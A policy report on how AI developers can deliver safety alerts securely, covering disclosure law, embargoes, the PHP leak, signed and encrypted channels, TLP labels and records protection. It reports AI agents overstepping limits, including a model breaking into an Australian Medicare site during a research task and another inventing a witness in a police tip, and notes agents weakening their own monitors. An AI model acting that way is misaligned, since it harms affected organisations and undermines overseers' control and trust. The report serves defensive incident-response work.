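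The law can bar a developer from sharing hazardous details even with a recipient it trusts. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify information about weapons of mass destruction, but only if the government owns, produced or controls it. A company's own transcript normally falls outside the order, but the developer's assessment of the transcript might be covered if staff wrote the assessment for the government or compared a protocol in the transcript with classified material. Nuclear weapon design is a special case because the government interprets the Atomic Energy Act as making such information secret from the moment anyone writes it down.

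A person needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know to read classified material. The developer could not send a classified assessment to a state emergency office whose staff have no clearances, or to the EU's AI Office without US approval. Classification can also prevent a federal agency from telling the developer that it recognises the protocol from its own secret files.

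Export controls can apply even when nothing is classified. The US Export Administration Regulations cover technology for developing or producing listed pathogens and toxins. Under these rules, showing the technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export. The EU's dual-use regulation also treats emailing such technology to a recipient outside the EU as an export. The sender may need a licence, depending on the content and the destination.

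Both sets of rules exempt information that is already public. A model's answer is hard to classify because it may combine published facts into a method that nobody has published. The US controls on hacking technology also exempt reporting a vulnerability to those who can fix it and responding to an incident. The biological controls appear to have no equivalent exemption, but a general description with no technical steps should usually fall outside them. A US developer could therefore warn a French agency immediately and seek a licence only if the agency needed the full text.

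### Coordinated disclosure and embargoes

Cybersecurity researchers and software makers handle dangerous details through an established process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who confirm it and write a patch, a change that removes the flaw. Companies that distribute the software may receive the patch early so that they can prepare. Everyone involved agrees to keep the details secret until a set time, an agreement called an embargo. When the embargo ends, the maintainers publish the patch and a description of the flaw together.

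Embargoes depend on trust. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* explains that participants label messages under the Traffic Light Protocol to show who may know what and when, but that the process is not legally binding. PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) notes that GitHub's form for private security advisories has no field for an embargo date, so the maintainer and the reporter have to agree on one themselves.

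An AI developer can be in the researcher's position. If its agent breaks into a company through an unknown flaw in commercial software, the software's maker needs the exact method to write a patch. The hacked company needs enough detail to secure its own machines, and a government agency may need only the product's name and the severity. Sending all three the same evidence file would give the method to people who can't fix the flaw.

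### The EU's duty to report exploited flaws

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and flaws in their digital products that attackers are already exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

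The manufacturer files its report through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national incident response team, normally in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and ENISA usually receives it at the same time. The national team forwards it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), manufacturers have to type each report into a web form, and a report sent to the wrong national team may be invalid.

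A flaw that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger the duty, however serious it is. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* adds that the 24-hour reporting period starts when the manufacturer is reasonably certain of the exploitation, and that a warning from a partner or customer can be enough to make it certain. An AI developer's alert could therefore start that period for a software maker. It is less clear whether the duty applies when an AI agent exploited the flaw without instructions. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) refers to exploitation by "a malicious actor", which may not describe an agent that was trying to finish a harmless task.

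#### When a national team may delay

The national team that first receives a report may delay forwarding it in some circumstances, which European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) defines. If its concern is the content of the report, the team must conclude that forwarding would create more risk than benefit, and that limits on handling the report would not reduce the risk enough. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

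- The manufacturer expects to provide a patch or another effective measure within 72 hours. If it misses that deadline, the team must forward the report.
- The report contains enough information to build an attack.
- The team can share a partial version that lets other countries protect themselves, with the full report to follow once a fix exists.
- The team is the go-between in a coordinated disclosure, and the parties have not yet agreed to release the details.

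The team can also withhold a report from a counterpart that attackers have breached or that can't keep the report confidential, and can stop using the platform if attackers compromise it. The team makes these decisions, though the manufacturer may ask for a delay. The team must tell ENISA why it is delaying the report and when it expects to forward it.

ENISA normally sees everything, but in particularly exceptional circumstances a manufacturer can limit what the agency sees of the 72-hour notification about a flaw. ENISA then learns only that a report exists, that the manufacturer has invoked security grounds and, in general terms, which product and what kind of attack are involved. This is close to sending a notice without its evidence file, and an AI regulator could adopt the same arrangement for hazardous outputs.

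#### The objection to a central store

One system now collects reports on unfixed flaws from across the EU. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Cyber Resilience Act, calls this collection a powerful tool for defenders and, "in the wrong hands, an extraordinary target". Whoever holds the reports faces what Bostrom calls a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which possessing information makes someone a target.

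Defenders of the system can reply that it holds only flaws that at least one attacker already knows, so national teams need the information more urgently than most people who might steal it. The early warning can also be very short, because the manufacturer only has to name the member states where the product is available and, for a severe incident, say whether it suspects a malicious act. The rules on delay also keep the most dangerous reports from reaching every national team.

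This reply is only partly convincing. A flaw known to one group of attackers becomes much more dangerous when thousands know it, and the Commission accepts that some reports would let people with limited skills build an attack. The power to stop forwarding after a breach helps only once somebody has noticed the breach. The case for central collection is therefore strong for short warnings but weaker for full technical detail, which could stay with the manufacturer until another team needs it.

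### What the PHP leak cost

In October 2026, an embargo failed on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) traces one of them to 2024, when a developer found signs of it but the project couldn't agree on a fix. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server remotely, and OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. The PHP project then made the fix its top priority and planned to release it on 22 October.

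News of the PHP flaws got out two days early. According to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), their reference numbers began circulating at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, with the wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* describes a forum post that also named the affected versions and warned that attackers could take over servers, but gave no technical details. People had passed the warning on without its embargo. The man who wrote the post later apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same (Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*).

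The PHP project brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. About five hours after the first leak, Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack, and copies spread after it deleted the original. At 07:41 on 21 October, the security company Chainguard released software containing the fix, more than six hours early. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* explains that releasing a fix early is risky because attackers routinely compare old and new versions of a program to find what changed, often within hours.

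Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but said he had believed attacks were already under way. Others involved disputed that, according to 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*, a Bulgarian summary of POLITICO's reporting. Amazon's data lend Lorenc some support. Its decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October and several more from about 02:00 on the 21st, before Chainguard acted, though Amazon couldn't tell whether they would have worked on real systems. Even so, the early release protected only the people who could use Chainguard's software, while everyone else had to wait.

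Published attack counts suggest that the leak did less damage than the headlines implied. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* quotes the head of Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, who counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the official release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions. Most of the attempts followed the planned publication, which would have happened without the leak.

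The clearest harm from the leak was disruption. French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline before they had a patch to install. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that Australia's signals agency took down the site that carried its advice. About three weeks after the release, ITPro's sources knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat was overblown.

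Other reports from November are less reassuring. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on Check Point security equipment from 30 October onwards, some using destructive tools. Another attacker got into a network affiliated with the US government. Since these attacks came after the patch, it is hard to say whether an orderly release would have prevented them.

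The EU's new platform had no part in the leak. In August nobody had evidence that attackers were exploiting the flaws, and the duty to report will not apply to the organisations that support open-source software until December 2027, according to Help Net Security. Two reference numbers, a range of versions and a severity score were enough to set off a scramble, so even a notice without technical detail needs clear limits on who may pass it on.

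### Why the danger lasts longer in biology

A patch removes most of a flaw's danger, but only for those who install it. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Censys that more than half of 50 million exposed servers remained unpatched on 19 November. Akamai reports estimates of only two to five million exposed machines, so the total is uncertain. A patch also can't recover what attackers stole before it arrived. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* warns that stolen passwords may go unused for weeks, by which time the victim has closed the case. Still, the flaw becomes less useful to attackers every month, and publishing the details eventually helps defenders more than attackers. The Cyber Resilience Act reflects this by having ENISA add a reported flaw to a public database after a fix is available, if the manufacturer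 agrees.

A working biological method doesn't expire in this way. Better vaccines or stricter checks on laboratory suppliers might make it less dangerous, but they take years. The Forum suggests sharing a model's weakness more widely after a patch, or after a set period such as 12 months. That makes sense for a jailbreak, which the developer can block, but applying the same schedule to a biological protocol obtained through the jailbreak would be a mistake.

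The longer a secret has to last, the more it matters how many organisations hold it. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance a year of leaking the secret, independently of the others. If 30 organisations hold a software flaw for ten weeks, about as long as the PHP repair took, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^(30 × 10/52), or about 6%. If the same 30 hold a biological method for ten years, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With three holders instead of 30, the ten-year chance falls to 26%. The 1% is invented, and the PHP case suggests that real embargoes can be far more likely to leak.

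The two fields also differ in who can use the full text. A software maker needs the details of a flaw to repair it, but a biological protocol has no maker to notify. The AI developer already has the transcript and can correct the model's behaviour itself, and police can look for the user without knowing how the method works. The main reason to show the protocol to an outsider is to check the developer's assessment of it, which one or two specialists can do under supervision.

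### The protocol in the example alert

Suppose a biologist on the developer's staff has read the protocol. The first message to the body that deals with biological threats could describe it like this:

| Fact | Wording in the alert |
|---|---|
| Agent or target | An agent subject to government restrictions |
| Stage of work | Laboratory work |
| Correctness | One qualified reviewer judged the protocol mostly correct, with moderate confidence |
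| Novelty | A specialist could assemble it from published papers |
| User's ability | Shows laboratory training; no evidence of access to restricted materials |

The recipient may well ask which agent is involved, because the answer affects whom it calls in. The developer can treat the agent's name like the exact threshold and give it only to a specific official.

The developer should replace the protocol in the transcript with a plain marker, such as "laboratory protocol removed, about one page". It then has to search the other 39 turns, because the user may have quoted steps in follow-up questions. The model's written reasoning and the classifier's logs may also contain fragments. The police can still receive the redacted turns about the biological work, since the rest of the conversation is better evidence of what the user intended than the protocol is.

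The developer should restrict access to the original transcript and delete working copies that it has no duty to preserve. It should check the export rules before showing the original to anyone abroad or to a foreign national at home. If the user relied on a jailbreak, the developer can share the prompt with other developers after blocking it and testing close variants. It should first remove any part that repeats the biology.

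## Secure channels and proof of who sent the alert

After the developer removes the protocol from the example alert, the rest must reach an office that can act on it, and the staff there must read it promptly, believe it and keep it safe. OpenAI's warning to Australia about the Medicare breach had problems at several of these steps. The details are known because a minister later tabled the correspondence in parliament.

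### The Medicare notification

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. The model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

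| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent breaches the Medicare site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally, after reviewing billions of earlier training and test runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a "daily sweep" of the inbox and begin triage |
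| 14 September | Staff begin to check whether the flaw is real, and the agency's security chief gives other technology executives a first warning |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have all heard |

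Other accounts, including TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), date the breach to 18 June. The two dates are compatible, because it was still 18 June in the United States.

In the email, OpenAI wrote that a model had found a way to make the server run commands without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. This is roughly what a notice should contain, but OpenAI described the incident as a "security vulnerability". Staff checking an inbox for tip-offs could easily take that for a report of a weakness rather than of a break-in that had already happened.

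The email also seems to have contained a mistake. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But the company's later statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Senders who report early will sometimes be wrong, so they need a way to send corrections to everyone who received the first version.

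OpenAI had known about the breach for four weeks before it sent the email. The company said it needed time to investigate and wanted to give the government a full account, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI apologised for both the intrusion and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform even with partial information" and to go through all the right channels, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

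Most of the changes OpenAI announced concern preventing and detecting such breaches. It cut off live internet access in the research environments involved and now gives models stored copies of web pages. It expanded its monitoring, which it says would now page staff for urgent review of similar activity. It also paused training and testing its most capable models with tools until it is confident in further safeguards.

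A better channel would have shortened only a small part of the delay. The breach went unnoticed for 54 days, OpenAI investigated for another 29, and the news then took nine days to reach the last of the national bodies. Still, nine days is a long time if an intruder is active. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

### Finding the right recipient

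An affected organisation needs a warning so that it can repair its own systems, and a national cyber agency needs one so that it can look for the same attack elsewhere. If the sender tells only the affected organisation, everyone else has to wait for staff there to understand the problem and pass it on. The Signals Directorate waited five days for Services Australia to do this, although OpenAI could have written to both on the same day.

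Senders can prepare by keeping a list of contacts and testing it in drills. The list should give roles, such as duty officer, because named people go on holiday and change jobs. Without a list, senders have to search for the right address each time, which becomes impractical when there are many incidents. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about intrusions and similar incidents involving its agents.

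Recipients can make themselves easier to find. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga advises businesses to write notification terms into their contracts with suppliers of AI agents. An organisation that has no contract with the developer whose agent broke in can't rely on such terms, but it can publish a security.txt file. This is a text file in a standard place on its website that gives a contact for security reports and can link to an encryption key. An intruder who controls the website could change the contact, so the sender should check it against a second source.

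#### California and the EU

Cal OES links to California's portal for AI incidents from a public page that also has a QR code. Large developers also use the portal to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, so staff need a way to separate urgent warnings from these routine documents immediately. Someone could copy the page or print a false QR code, so senders should reach the portal through an address they have already checked.

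In the EU, one event can require two reports, one under the AI Act and one under the Cyber Resilience Act. If an AI agent used a flaw in a European software product to enter a hospital's network, the AI provider might have to report to the AI Office while the software's manufacturer reported through ENISA's platform. The two reports should share a reference number, or officials may count the event twice.

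#### The US federal process

The United States has not settled on a single federal route for AI safety alerts. On 15 October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force held its first formal meeting and created three committees, including one on reporting and response led by Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that his task includes developing "protocols and mechanisms" for AI laboratories to send the government early warnings and standardised notifications about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that, according to the White House, the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

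Michael reported progress on national reporting standards on 12 November. On 3 December, officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to discuss a voluntary accord the companies had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the next published milestones, which are deadlines for hiring outside auditors, convening board committees and setting minimum internal controls. It lists no deadline for a reporting channel.

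Until Michael's committee finishes, a developer has to choose among several federal contacts. It can volunteer information to NIST, the NSA and CISA under their joint practices, or brief the White House directly, as Anthropic did in October. Each office may assume another is handling the case, so a developer that contacts several should name them all in the notice and ask which will take charge.

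### Proving the sender's identity

If anyone can send an alert, the staff who read them have to consider that each one may be a hoax. Australia's public service minister, Katy Gallagher, said that the inbox OpenAI used attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. An email sent under a famous AI company's name and offering "supporting evidence" also resembles phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into opening a harmful file. Staff can check the sender much faster if both sides have agreed on a method in advance.

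The false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police shows how little an open form can reveal about who submitted it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. On a police page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named there. According to Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii* (2026), the page contained no description of a suspect, so the model had invented that as well.

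UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank and the form still accepted the tip. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it. Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam, and the filter might have treated a real witness's message the same way. The police also review tips before passing them to investigators, which might have stopped this one. But nobody in the department knew that a machine had written it until Anthropic told them on 7 October.

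Websites can defend against automated submissions by setting puzzles that are hard for software, limiting the number of submissions, or including hidden fields that people don't see but programs fill in. None of these is ideal for AI safety alerts, because a developer's monitor is software and may have a genuine warning to send. The recipient needs to know which organisation is responsible for a message, regardless of whether a person or a program wrote it.

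#### Digital signatures

A digital signature can show which organisation sent an alert. The developer creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and gives the public one to the recipient in advance. To sign an alert, the developer's software computes a hash, a short string that changes if the text changes. It then uses the private key to sign the hash. The recipient's software uses the public key to check the signature against the text it received. The check fails if someone has altered the text or signed with a different key.

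The developer and the recipient have to exchange keys safely, since a hoaxer could send a false alert with a matching false key. They can compare keys in person, or by phone on a number the recipient already had. The signed text should also include the date, a serial number and the recipient's name. Otherwise someone could resend an old alert, or forward it to another agency as if the developer had addressed it there, and the signature would still be valid.

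Ordinary email is weaker proof of who sent an alert. The receiving server can usually confirm that a message came from the company's domain, but a message from someone who has taken over an employee's account would also pass this check. Similarly, an intruder who can use the developer's private key can sign false alerts. The developer can reduce that risk by keeping the key on a separate device that requires a person to approve each use.

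Employees and outside researchers may need to stay anonymous, so a portal can't require a company signature from everyone. It can give an anonymous sender a random code to use when returning to add evidence or answer questions. The code shows that the same person has come back without revealing who it is. Recipients will probably take longer to check these reports than signed ones, which is a reasonable tradeoff for allowing anonymous reports. An alert with a valid signature can still be wrong or incomplete, because a developer's monitor can be mistaken and a developer can leave out embarrassing facts.

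### Keeping the channel independent

An alert may concern an AI agent that has access to the developer's email, chat or logs. If the alert travels through those systems, the agent might read it, delay it, change it or delete the evidence. A human intruder who has taken over the developer's network might do the same. The people handling the alert should therefore use accounts and devices that the agent or intruder can't reach, and a telephone number that doesn't depend on the developer's network.

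The evidence needs the same separation. The Mitiga executive writes that agents have weakened their own monitors in the past, and recommends treating an agent's account of its actions as only a claim. The affected organisation's logs are better evidence if its own systems recorded them and the agent could not alter them. But logs are typically kept for 90 days, and OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the breach. If Services Australia kept its logs for 90 days, those from the breach had six days left when the email arrived and about one day left when staff confirmed the flaw.

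An AI system that helps write an alert is also part of the channel. OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to word and format parts of the email to Services Australia, according to Guardian Australia's reporting, as summarised in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. People checked the final version and sent it. Nothing suggests that the AI caused any of the problems. However, if an alert accused a model of deceiving its developer, the developer should not ask that model to draft or summarise it. A closely related model might have the same fault.

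Staff can block an alert too. The team that ran a failed test may want to understand it fully before telling anyone, and senior managers may worry about publicity. According to British Columbia's complaint, OpenAI's leaders overruled reviewers who wanted to refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police. A developer can let a security officer outside the affected team send an alert without that team's approval, and can record the reasons if a manager stops it. But the officer may send a mistaken alert that the team could have corrected, so the team should have a short, fixed time to comment before the alert goes out.

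If an automated monitor can sign messages with the developer's main key, anyone who takes over the monitor can send convincing false alerts. Giving the monitor its own key lets the recipient see that no person has reviewed the message. The developer can also limit how many alerts the monitor may send in an hour, and cancel its key without disabling the one staff use.

### Encrypting the content

Most email providers encrypt messages in transit between servers, but the messages can remain readable in the sender's and recipient's mailboxes, where an administrator or intruder may open them. With end-to-end encryption, only the intended recipient's device can decrypt the message. The sender's software encrypts the message with a new random key, then encrypts that key with the recipient's public key. The recipient's device uses the matching private key to recover the random key and decrypt the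 message.

Email encryption often leaves the subject line readable, and anyone who handles the message can usually see who sent it, who received it and when. A case number in the subject line reveals almost nothing, unlike "Pathogen protocol from user in Leeds", which would give away much of what the encryption was meant to hide. Just knowing that an AI company has written to an agency for biological threats may interest a journalist or an attacker, and a portal that handles many kinds of report hides this better than a dedicated address.

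Strict encryption can also delay a warning. If the duty officer's private key is on a colleague's laptop, nobody can read the alert until the colleague returns. A sender without a working key for the recipient should phone with a short notice that contains no sensitive detail, then arrange a secure transfer. Even when the matter is urgent, the sender shouldn't send the full file unencrypted, because the recipient rarely needs all of it to start responding.

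### Marking who may see it

Encryption doesn't stop anyone from passing on the text of an alert once the recipient has opened it. The sender can set limits on sharing with Traffic Light Protocol labels. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol. The current version has four colours and a stricter form of amber.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use in an AI alert |
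|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual people who receive it | An exact detector threshold, shown to one official |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A notice about a possible biological threat |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know | A flaw that a security company must help its clients to fix |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A jailbreak that the developer has already blocked |
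| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public summary of the incident |

A recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the sender first. If the sender doesn't define the "community" for a green label, the protocol assumes people who work in cybersecurity. That would be a poor audience for many biological warnings, so an AI developer should name the group it has in mind.

A label that is too strict can keep an alert from people who need to see it. An official who receives a red notice can't show it to the colleague who knows most about the subject, and a strict amber label prevents a health agency from passing a notice to the police. The developer can solve this by adding named exceptions, such as "may be shared with the national police".

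The label should appear in the email's subject line, at the start of the text and on every page of an attachment, so that it remains when someone copies only part of the alert. A visible label might have preserved the embargo on the PHP warning as people passed it on, though it can't stop someone who ignores it. The protocol also doesn't override a law that requires an agency to disclose a document.

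### Confirming receipt and escalating

An automatic reply shows only that a server has accepted the message. In a useful confirmation, a person names whoever is now responsible and tells the sender when they will hear more. Without one, the sender may believe the recipient is dealing with a danger that nobody there has read about. OpenAI's email waited almost 36 hours, longer than a once-a-day check should allow, so the first check after it arrived must have missed it or come late.

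A legal deadline for reporting doesn't necessarily mean that someone will read the alert in time. A developer with 24 hours to report an imminent danger might satisfy the law by sending an email in the first hour, even if nobody opened it until the next day. A law could require the recipient to staff the channel around the clock, or require the sender to keep trying until a person answers.

The sender should decide before an emergency how long it will wait for a reply and whom it will try next. For a threat to life, it might call one office at once, a second after 15 minutes and a senior official after an hour. If nobody is exploiting a flaw, waiting a working day may be acceptable. OpenAI had senior contacts in Australia. According to Antena 3, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister on 1 September, nine days before the email, and did not mention the breach.

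Several routes are safer than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each route has a 10% chance of failing to reach a person in time. With three independent routes, the chance that all fail is 0.1^3, or 0.1%. If all three lead to inboxes that the same employee checks, the chance stays at about 10%, because that employee's absence would make all three fail. A telephone call to another office therefore adds more protection than a second email to the first.

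If every developer telephones a minister about every near-miss, ministers will stop answering, so developers should use an agreed scale of severity. They should also tell each new contact whom they have already tried, so that the contacts don't start separate investigations.

### Storing the file

An alert that arrives safely can still leak from the recipient. In January 2024, intruders got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which CISA used to collect information from facilities holding dangerous chemicals. They entered through an Ivanti remote-access device, days after CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect the same product. The tool contained the facilities' security plans, assessments of their weaknesses and personal details of people they had submitted for checks against terrorism records.

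CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken any data. It said that it had encrypted the information and that the intruders' level of access did not reveal the keys. But it could not rule out access to some of the data, and in June 2024 it began warning the more than 100,000 companies and people affected. CISA had lost its authority to run the programme when the law behind it expired in July 2023, yet the tool still held sensitive submissions about six months later. Deleting data that an agency no longer needs, or archiving it offline, reduces the amount a breach can expose.

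Courts have had similar trouble. In August 2025, the US federal judiciary acknowledged sophisticated attacks on its electronic filing system, and Politico reported that they might have exposed the identities of confidential informants. Some courts then stopped keeping sealed documents in the main system. A developer that files an evidence file under seal can't assume that hackers can't reach it.

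Services Australia also shows that a recipient can struggle with its own incidents. Auditors found that it reported 117 of 165 notifiable data breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. The agency's privacy incidents rose from 3,646 in 2020–21 to 11,413 in 2024–25, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. The notifiable breaches that criminals caused mostly involved customers who gave their sign-in details to impostors, so these figures don't show that the agency's servers are easy to break into. But they suggest a sender should ask how a recipient will store a file and how quickly it would report losing one.

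A recipient can limit the damage from a theft by keeping evidence files apart from the inbox that receives notices, because the inbox has to be open to outsiders. It can also restrict each file to the people working on the case, log every time someone opens it and set a date for deletion. Those people should not be able to edit the log. The developer can help most by sending less, because that leaves less to steal from the recipient.

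### The route of the example alert

Suppose a reviewer at the developer honestly believes that the user in the example alert is close to causing deaths, so the emergency exception allows disclosure to a US government body. The developer has already exchanged keys with the office that deals with biological threats. A security officer outside the team that built the model telephones the duty officer there, then sends this notice, signed and encrypted, from a device that the model can't reach:

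> TLP:AMBER+STRICT, case 0147, message 1. This message may also be shared with the FBI. A model gave a user laboratory instructions involving a restricted biological agent. One qualified reviewer considers them mostly correct. We believe there is a danger to life. We have the transcript but have not attached it. Please confirm by telephone within 30 minutes. If we hear nothing, we will call the FBI directly.

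The subject line contains only the label and the case number. If the duty officer confirms, the developer records the officer's name and the time, and asks who will contact the police. If nobody answers, the security officer calls the FBI and tells the first office about that call, so that the two don't unknowingly work on the same case.

The developer keeps the transcript in restricted storage until the recipient says which turns it needs and where it will keep them. If the reviewer later finds that the protocol would not work, the developer sends "Case 0147, message 2" to everyone who received the first message and asks them to forward the correction to anyone they have told.

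## Legal protection of an alert after it is received

Once the office that deals with biological threats has received the example alert, a journalist could request a copy, or the office could pass it to another agency. A regulator or someone suing the developer could use it as evidence. If the alert included advice from the developer's lawyers, the developer could lose legal privilege, the right to keep that advice out of court. A law that prevents one of these outcomes often doesn't prevent the others.

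| Law or agreement | Public release | Onward sharing | Use in enforcement or lawsuits | Loss of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Exempt from records requests | Allowed, after officials weigh the risks | No protection | No protection |
| New York RAISE Act | Exempt, including copies at other state agencies | Allowed, and officials may weigh the risks | No protection | No protection |
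| Illinois SB 315 | Exempt | Allowed, after officials weigh the risks | No protection | No protection |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Duty of confidentiality, with exceptions | Allowed between authorities | No protection | No protection |
| US Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 4 | Exempt if it is confidential business information | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exempt | Only for listed purposes | Bars most regulatory use, and lawsuits over the sharing itself | Protected |
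| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Not among the permitted uses | Only for listed safety uses | Not among the permitted uses, but cannot bind courts or agencies | Uncertain |

### Public release

SB 53's exemption from the California Public Records Act covers only reports of critical safety incidents, developers' summaries of risks from internal use, and reports by employees, according to the text on Counsel Stack. An alert about a lesser event, such as the example alert, may not qualify. Another exemption in California's general records law, for the Office of Emergency Services' investigation and security files, might cover it, but the developer would be relying on the state to make that argument.

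The New York law has a similar exemption. Illinois goes further and lists five kinds of exempt record, including unredacted audit reports and the auditors' working papers. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* seems to cite the wrong section. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers other legal duties. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but an employee who wants to stay anonymous may not want to depend on that. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the Act's effective date as 1 January 2027. The section on incident reports sets no later date, so those duties start then rather than in 2028.

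Federal agencies must release records on request unless one of nine exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from an outside party. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether that assurance is essential, so a developer should get one in writing before sending anything. Agencies must normally notify the company and let it object before they release information that might be confidential.

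Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers confidential commercial information, is more likely to protect a detector's error rate than the fact that a model broke into a hospital. In 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington held that information is not commercial merely because its release could make a company lose business. Other exemptions protect personal privacy and classified material, so a user's name has some protection even if it has no commercial value. A hazardous protocol is harder to protect because it is neither personal nor commercial, and a private company's transcript is usually unclassified.

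In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain while applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets, source code, public security and the conduct of investigations. They may request only strictly necessary data, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. Article 55 expressly applies these rules to reports from providers of the most capable models.

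Article 78 exempts disclosures that EU trade secrets law permits, such as those that reveal wrongdoing in the public interest or exercise freedom of expression. People can also request documents from the Commission under a separate regulation on public access. The Commission can refuse if release would harm commercial interests or an investigation, but it must then consider whether there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

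Parliaments can obtain records that are unavailable to the public. On 23 November 2026, Australia's government services minister, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach. Information Age reports that she did so after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, and that ABC News had already obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia. The tabled messages showed that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

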